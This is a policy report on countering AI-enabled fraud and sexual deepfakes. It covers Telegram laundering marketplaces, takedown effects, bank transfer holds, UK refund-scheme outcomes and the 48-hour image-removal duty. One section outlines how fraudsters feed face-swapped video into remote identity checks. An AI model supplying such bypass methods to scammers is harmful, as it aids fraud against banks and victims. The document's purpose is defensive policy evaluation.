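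Merchants can also change marketplaces without police action. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) describes a vendor of phishing and money-laundering services that has used two of these marketplaces. The vendor left one in April 2026 and was trading on Xinbi by about May, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). It had also bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames, which makes it harder to track across marketplaces.

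Nearly all the figures for these marketplaces come from Elliptic, which sells blockchain tracing and helped with the Xinbi seizure. The figures measure transaction value, much of it money that launderers are moving for scammers. A dollar that passes through several merchants can count several times, so the totals are not estimates of losses or profits.

### How much of the marketplaces' trade is in AI tools

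Merchants on Tudou sold face-swapping and voice-cloning software to scammers, but nobody has published what share of trade these products made up. The Hacker News cites a Chainalysis estimate that sellers of all kinds of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024. Even if all those sales had gone through Huione, which averaged roughly $7 billion a year, they would have been about 5% of its average annual trade, and AI tools would have been only part of that.

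The same source reports that payments to sellers of AI services grew by 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024, a 20-fold increase each year and an 8,000-fold increase over three years. The rate is this high mainly because there were almost no sales at the beginning. Even if AI sellers had received the whole $375.9 million in 2024, they would have received only about $47,000 in 2021.

Closing a guarantee marketplace reduces the supply of AI tools only indirectly. It may still prevent a lot of fraud, because scammers who can't launder money or buy lists of targets have less use for a cloned voice. Evaluators should credit the closure with disrupting money laundering and the sale of target lists, and shouldn't count the marketplace's whole turnover as AI-enabled crime prevented.

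### Deleting channels or arresting owners

Telegram deleted Huione's and Xinbi's channels at the same time in May 2025, which allows a rough comparison. Huione closed, while Xinbi recovered and grew, so the loss of channels alone can't explain Huione's closure. Huione also faced action by the US Treasury and already owned part of a marketplace that could take its merchants.

| Action | What followed |
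|---|---|
| Telegram deletes Huione's channels, as the US Treasury acts against its parent company (May 2025) | Huione closes and sends merchants to Tudou |
| Telegram deletes Xinbi's channels (May 2025) | Xinbi opens new channels and grows |
| Cambodia and China arrest the Prince Group's chairman (January 2026) | Tudou's fraud groups stop trading within days |
| US sanctions, channel seizures and wallet seizures against Xinbi (September 2026) | Main channel disappears; later effect unknown |

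The arrest seems to have had a stronger effect than the deletions. An owner who controls the deposits and has political protection is harder to replace than a channel, which a marketplace can replace in minutes. An arrest also gives other owners a reason to leave the business before the police reach them. But this is only one case, and the arrest's effect on Tudou is inferred from timing and corporate links, because the man arrested ran the Prince Group, not Tudou.

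Arrests depend on cooperation from the country where the owner lives. Chen Zhi's arrest followed months of growing police activity against scam compounds in Cambodia, and American or British police could not have made it alone. Deleting channels requires only Telegram's agreement or a court order that Telegram obeys. Telegram deleted the channels in 2025 but then let Xinbi rebuild. Deletion would probably work better if Telegram removed new channels as soon as they appeared, because merchants and customers would have to keep finding one another.

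Neither action shows how much of the total trade moved. Xinbi's $35 million a day includes business it already had, along with any it gained from Huione and Tudou. To measure displacement, an analyst would need daily totals for all the main marketplaces before and after each closure. Elliptic probably has much of this data and could publish it without naming customers.

### The closure of the largest deepfake forum

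The largest forum for sexual deepfakes closed in early May 2025. In a notice, its operators blamed a service provider's permanent withdrawal and said they had lost too much data to continue. The closure removed a large public collection of abusive videos, years of technical advice, and the place where many buyers found people to make deepfakes.

The evidence on where the forum's users went is weak. Posts increased on the image board where people request sexual images, and many new sellers appeared on Fiverr. Both changes are consistent with users moving from the forum, but both have other plausible explanations.

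Researchers who archived the forum before it closed could produce better evidence by searching other sites for the makers' usernames, contact addresses and watermarks. Makers often keep at least one of these so that customers can recognise them. The search would show what share of makers resurfaced and how long they took. It would miss people who changed their names or moved to private groups, so the true share could be higher.

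Closing a public forum can prevent harm even if most of its paid makers continue elsewhere. A victim's colleagues or relatives can easily find a video on a well-known public site, and newcomers can learn from the guides posted beside it. Both are harder in private groups. Counting the makers who moved would not measure this difference.

### Why some closures last

The attack-for-hire data show that closing services does not always move the whole trade elsewhere at once. Attacks fell in December 2022, and 23 services disappeared for good. An earlier campaign against the services' PayPal accounts also reduced at least one seller's revenue for much longer than six weeks. But critics who say that the trade always moves elsewhere are nearly right about determined sellers who lose only a web address, as the second wave of seizures showed.

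How long a closure lasts seems to depend mainly on what the seller loses. Web addresses are cheap, and some sellers keep spares. Losing a bank account, a customer database or their freedom sets sellers back much more. The deepfake forum apparently failed because it lost its data as well as its supplier, though a competent operator could have kept a backup. Investigators who seize a nudify business's web address should therefore try to take its servers and customer records too.

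Closing a service also achieves less when its competitors stay open. Huione's merchants could move to other marketplaces on the day it closed, and the two largest attack-for-hire services stayed open throughout both waves. Pirated-software sellers did worse because one manufacturer pursued all of them at once. Closing the ten biggest nudify sites on the same day would probably achieve more than closing one a month, because customers of the first site couldn't move to the second.

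Customers also differ in how hard they will look for a replacement when a site closes. In the attack-for-hire study, about three quarters of the IP addresses that connected to seized sites connected to only one, which suggests that many users knew of no other. Nudify sites attract many casual users like these. An organised fraud group will keep looking, and its usual supplier will probably send it the new web address.

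A regulator can plan for this before the first closure by listing the sellers' likely replacements and asking search engines, hosts and payment firms to watch for them. It should also keep enough staff for the two months after the closure. In the attack-for-hire case, the first sites reopened within hours, but the market took about six weeks to recover. Action against new addresses and payment accounts is most likely to prolong the fall in activity if it comes during those six weeks.

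## Stopping the fraud or removing the image after the tool has been used

A cloned voice is worth buying only if somebody sends money because of it. A bank can stop the payment without knowing whether the voice came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a good mimic. Stopping even a modest share of payments can sharply reduce the profit of a fraudster who has costs to cover. In an invented example, a fraudster takes £6,000 a month from victims and spends £4,000 on phone lists, AI tools and people who lend out their bank accounts. If banks stop 21% of the payments, income drops by £1,260 and profit falls from £2,000 to £740.

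A refund alone doesn't have this effect, because the fraudster keeps the money, but it gives whoever pays it a reason to prevent the next fraud.

Unlike fraudsters, people who make fake nudes often want an audience more than money. Removing the image reduces that audience, but it doesn't affect people who make the images only for themselves.

### Where a cloned-voice scam can be stopped

Suppose a grandmother answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson saying that the police have arrested him and he needs £5,000 for bail. She sends the money to the account the caller names, and within minutes someone moves it to another account.

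The grandmother could find out during the call that it is fake. Some institutions now help people check who is calling. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), major banks there send a notification through their apps when they ring a customer, so a call without one is suspect. The police also plan to test a single number prefix for official calls. Neither measure can confirm that a caller is her grandson, so she has to hang up and ring him on a number she already has.

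The same police report describes 391 cases in which scammers used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. Victims typically discovered the fraud when they checked with the real owner after paying. Checking before they paid would have prevented the loss, but only through another channel, because replies to the hijacked account go to the scammer.

The next opportunity to stop the fraud is when she makes the payment. A delay gives her time to calm down and reach her grandson. Fintech News Singapore reports that since October 2025, Singapore's major banks have rejected some suspicious transfers, or held them for 24 hours, when an account with at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within a day.

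That threshold means at least S$25,000 has to leave the account. About 78% of scam cases recorded by Singapore's police in the first half of 2026 involved less than S$10,000, too little to trigger the hold on their own. But those cases accounted for at most 11% of the money lost. The rule is therefore better suited to reducing total losses than to protecting the typical victim.

Some victims won't believe a warning. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to block a person's transfers in such cases, but they had issued only two orders by 21 August that year, according to Fintech News Singapore.

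The receiving bank can also stop the money if it notices that a new account is collecting payments from strangers, or that the account's name doesn't match the person the sender meant to pay. In a Singapore trial, police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for each account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Singapore passed a law in September 2026 that lets police order banks to share information and disable scam accounts. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their accounts.

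Once a victim has sent the money, the only option left is to try to recover it. Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to about 24% of reported losses in that period, but freezing money doesn't guarantee that victims get it back. The police also describe scammers sending couriers to collect cash, gold and luxury watches. Checks on bank transfers can't stop those handovers, though a bank may still question a large cash withdrawal.

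### The cost of delays to honest customers

Most large transfers are legitimate, so even an accurate fraud-detection system delays many customers making them. Suppose one large transfer in 500 is a scam, and a bank's system flags 80% of the scams and 2% of the legitimate transfers. The bank would then delay about 12 customers making legitimate transfers for each scam it catches.

Singapore's central bank accepts that a substantial number of flagged payments are legitimate, but gives no percentage (MAS, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, 2026). The country's banking association advised customers to plan urgent transactions, such as share purchases, in advance (ABS, 2025). One newspaper reader complained about a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank.

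British evidence suggests that the burden of stronger payment checks can be kept fairly small. The checks seem to have slowed mainly higher-risk payments, and use of the main instant-payment system continued to grow. But a mistaken hold can still make someone lose a house purchase, so banks should offer a quick way to confirm a genuine payment. They should also publish how many held payments turn out to be genuine.

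### What happened when British banks had to refund victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse to refund customers who were not cautious enough, unless they were vulnerable.

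Making the receiving firm pay was the bigger change. Many large banks had already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but the banks that held fraudsters' accounts had generally paid nothing.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, compared the scheme's first year with 2023:

| Measure | 2023 or before the scheme | After it began |
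|---|---|---|
| Value of scams | – | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

These figures cover all kinds of scams, so they can't show how many involved a cloned voice. They also leave out scams that victims took more than a few months to report. This omission matters most for investment fraud, which can take an average of 18 months to come to light. The banking trade body reported a rise in claims in 2025, but it counted cases by the date banks closed them, and many of those scams had happened before the scheme began.

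The scheme applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, so this pattern alone isn't conclusive. But banks also said in interviews that the scheme had led them to add controls or introduce them sooner, so it probably caused a good part of the fall.

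Some of the fraud may have moved to other types of payment. Losses to scams involving international transfers, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but the main estimate already includes many of these losses.

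The fall in fraud is evidence against the critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026), who say the scheme does little more than pay people back. Banks' total spending on refunds didn't rise, because there was less fraud to refund. But prevention and administration cost them an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding the likely fall in scams not yet reported and subtracting the whole rise in international scams changes the result to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

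### Whether refunds make people careless

People who expect a refund might take more risks, or invent a scam to claim one. So far there is little sign of either. The payments regulator's own data show that firms rejected about 2% of claims in the first quarter of 2026 because the customer had not been cautious enough, down from an average of 3% over the previous four quarters (PSR, 2026). Frontier Economics found that firms had rejected only 0.2% of claims as false.

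Neither percentage directly measures behaviour. Banks told Frontier Economics that they found the caution rule hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected false claims that they couldn't prove. A January 2025 survey is more persuasive. It found that only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. Carelessness could increase as more people learn about the scheme, so the regulator should repeat the survey and compare how people who know about it and people who don't respond to payment warnings.

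### Who bears the loss in Singapore and Australia

Singapore has a much narrower rule. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, gives banks and phone companies duties to prevent phishing (Goh and Tok, 2024). It excludes any transfer the victim authorised, and a company has to pay only if it breached a duty (K&L Gates, 2025).

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also covers online platforms. Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026) reports that most of the framework's duties begin on 31 March 2027. Draft rules published in June 2026 would divide liability among the companies involved and require automatic refunds of verified losses under A$3,000.

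| | United Kingdom | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers transfers the victim was tricked into making | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companies that may have to pay | Sending and receiving payment firms | Banks and phone companies | Banks, phone companies and online platforms |
| Refund without proof that a company was at fault | Yes, up to £85,000 | No | Proposed for losses under A$3,000 |

The grandmother who sent £5,000 would normally get at least £4,900 back in Britain. In Singapore, the framework would give her nothing because she made the transfer herself, as victims did in 80.8% of the scams reported there in the first half of 2026. In Australia, her loss would exceed the proposed limit for automatic refunds, so she would have to seek compensation through a complaint or in court.

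Complaints against banks can succeed. In April 2026, Australia's financial complaints body ordered a bank to refund A$475,000 to customers who had brought in a scammer's payment instructions. The instructions carried one bank's logo but gave an account number at another, a mismatch that checking the number would have revealed.

Singapore's scam losses still fell by 17.9% in the year to the first half of 2026, so a country can reduce fraud without compulsory refunds for these transfers. It introduced many other measures at about the same time, so it is impossible to credit any one of them with the fall. The advantage of the British rule is that banks lose money when their controls fail, even if nobody can prove which control was missing. Australia's rule could have the same effect on the platforms where many scams begin, but there are no results yet.

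### Face swaps in remote identity checks

Fraudsters also need accounts to receive the money. A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a photograph of an identity document and a live video of the applicant's face. The fraudster submits a stolen or forged document, generates a video of a face that matches it, and sends that video to the bank's app in place of live footage from the camera.

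Of the 17 tools that the World Economic Forum examined, only five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could send the result into a live identity check. Common weaknesses were delayed reactions to instructions, unnatural expressions and poor handling of changing light. These findings suggest three countermeasures: giving the applicant unpredictable instructions, changing the light on the face and checking that the video comes from the device's camera.

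The findings on face-swapping tools come from sellers' documents and websites, so they don't show how often any countermeasure would work. A bank should test countermeasures with volunteers and record both how many fakes get through and how many genuine customers fail. Genuine customers may fail because an old phone or a disability can also make someone slow to respond. Asking someone on an ordinary video call to cover their nose isn't a dependable test, because the product that 404 Media's reporter tried passed it.

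Since some criminals trick real people into completing the check, banks also need to watch new accounts and limit how much money can pass through them at first.

### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, prohibits knowingly publishing non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). A year later, a separate duty took effect for websites and apps that host users' posts. They must let people report such images, and must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

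The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. It also prepared a warning letter for nudify services without a removal process, though the FTC says in the letter that it is not making a formal finding of a violation. The duty fits those services poorly, because a service that sends each image privately to its customer may have nothing public to remove. Laws that ban the tools address these services more directly.

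Complaints will show the FTC some failures, but not how well the removal duty works overall. To judge that, the agency would need to know what share of valid requests platforms meet within 48 hours, how many people see each image before it is removed, and how often removed images reappear within a month. The study that found more posts on an anonymous image board around the Act's passage doesn't measure the duty's effect, because the duty began a year later.

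Removal does not undo the harm of making the image or sharing it for the first time. If a pupil posts a fake nude of a classmate in the morning, half the school may have seen it by lunch. The 48-hour removal period begins only when she makes a valid request, and she may not find out about the image for weeks. Removal can still keep a future employer or a new group of strangers from finding it. But if making the image and first sharing it caused 70% of the harm, even perfect removal could prevent no more than 30%.

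A refund can return a fraud victim's money, but it doesn't undo all the harm. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of victims reported long-term effects. There is no equivalent of a refund for someone whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her. Prevention is therefore more valuable, relative to acting afterwards, for fake nudes than for fraud.

### Matching copies and supporting victims

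Someone who gets an image removed from one platform may later find it on another. Matching services reduce this problem by turning the image into a digital fingerprint, a short code that platforms can compare with new uploads. Victims can create the fingerprint on their own devices, so they don't have to send the image to anyone. Some kinds of fingerprint still match after someone resizes or compresses the image, but heavy editing can defeat them.

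Matching is less effective against nudified images than against leaked photographs, because a user can make a new fake with a different fingerprint in seconds. Matching also requires a copy of the image, which the victim may not have if she has only heard about it from friends.

Support workers can search for copies and send removal requests so that the victim doesn't have to keep looking at the images. They can also help her record where an image appeared before it is removed, in case she goes to the police. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a reference number and keep the victim informed of its progress. Without a reference number, she can't easily prove when the 48 hours began.

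### Whether people will abuse removal requests

A false request could lead a platform to remove lawful material, such as a news photograph or an adult performer's own pictures. Platforms have a reason to remove anything they are unsure about, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image, while the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. A small platform may not have anyone to examine a difficult case within two days.

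This is a serious weakness in the law's incentives, but there don't seem to be any good figures on how often people exploit it. Platforms could provide them by publishing how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject, and how many removals they reverse after an objection. With a platform's agreement, researchers could also request the removal of harmless pictures of themselves and count how many it removes.

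Shared fingerprints, like shared warnings about accounts, can spread one platform's mistake to the others. Each platform should therefore have a person check disputed matches, and the matching service should delete any fingerprint that came from a false report.
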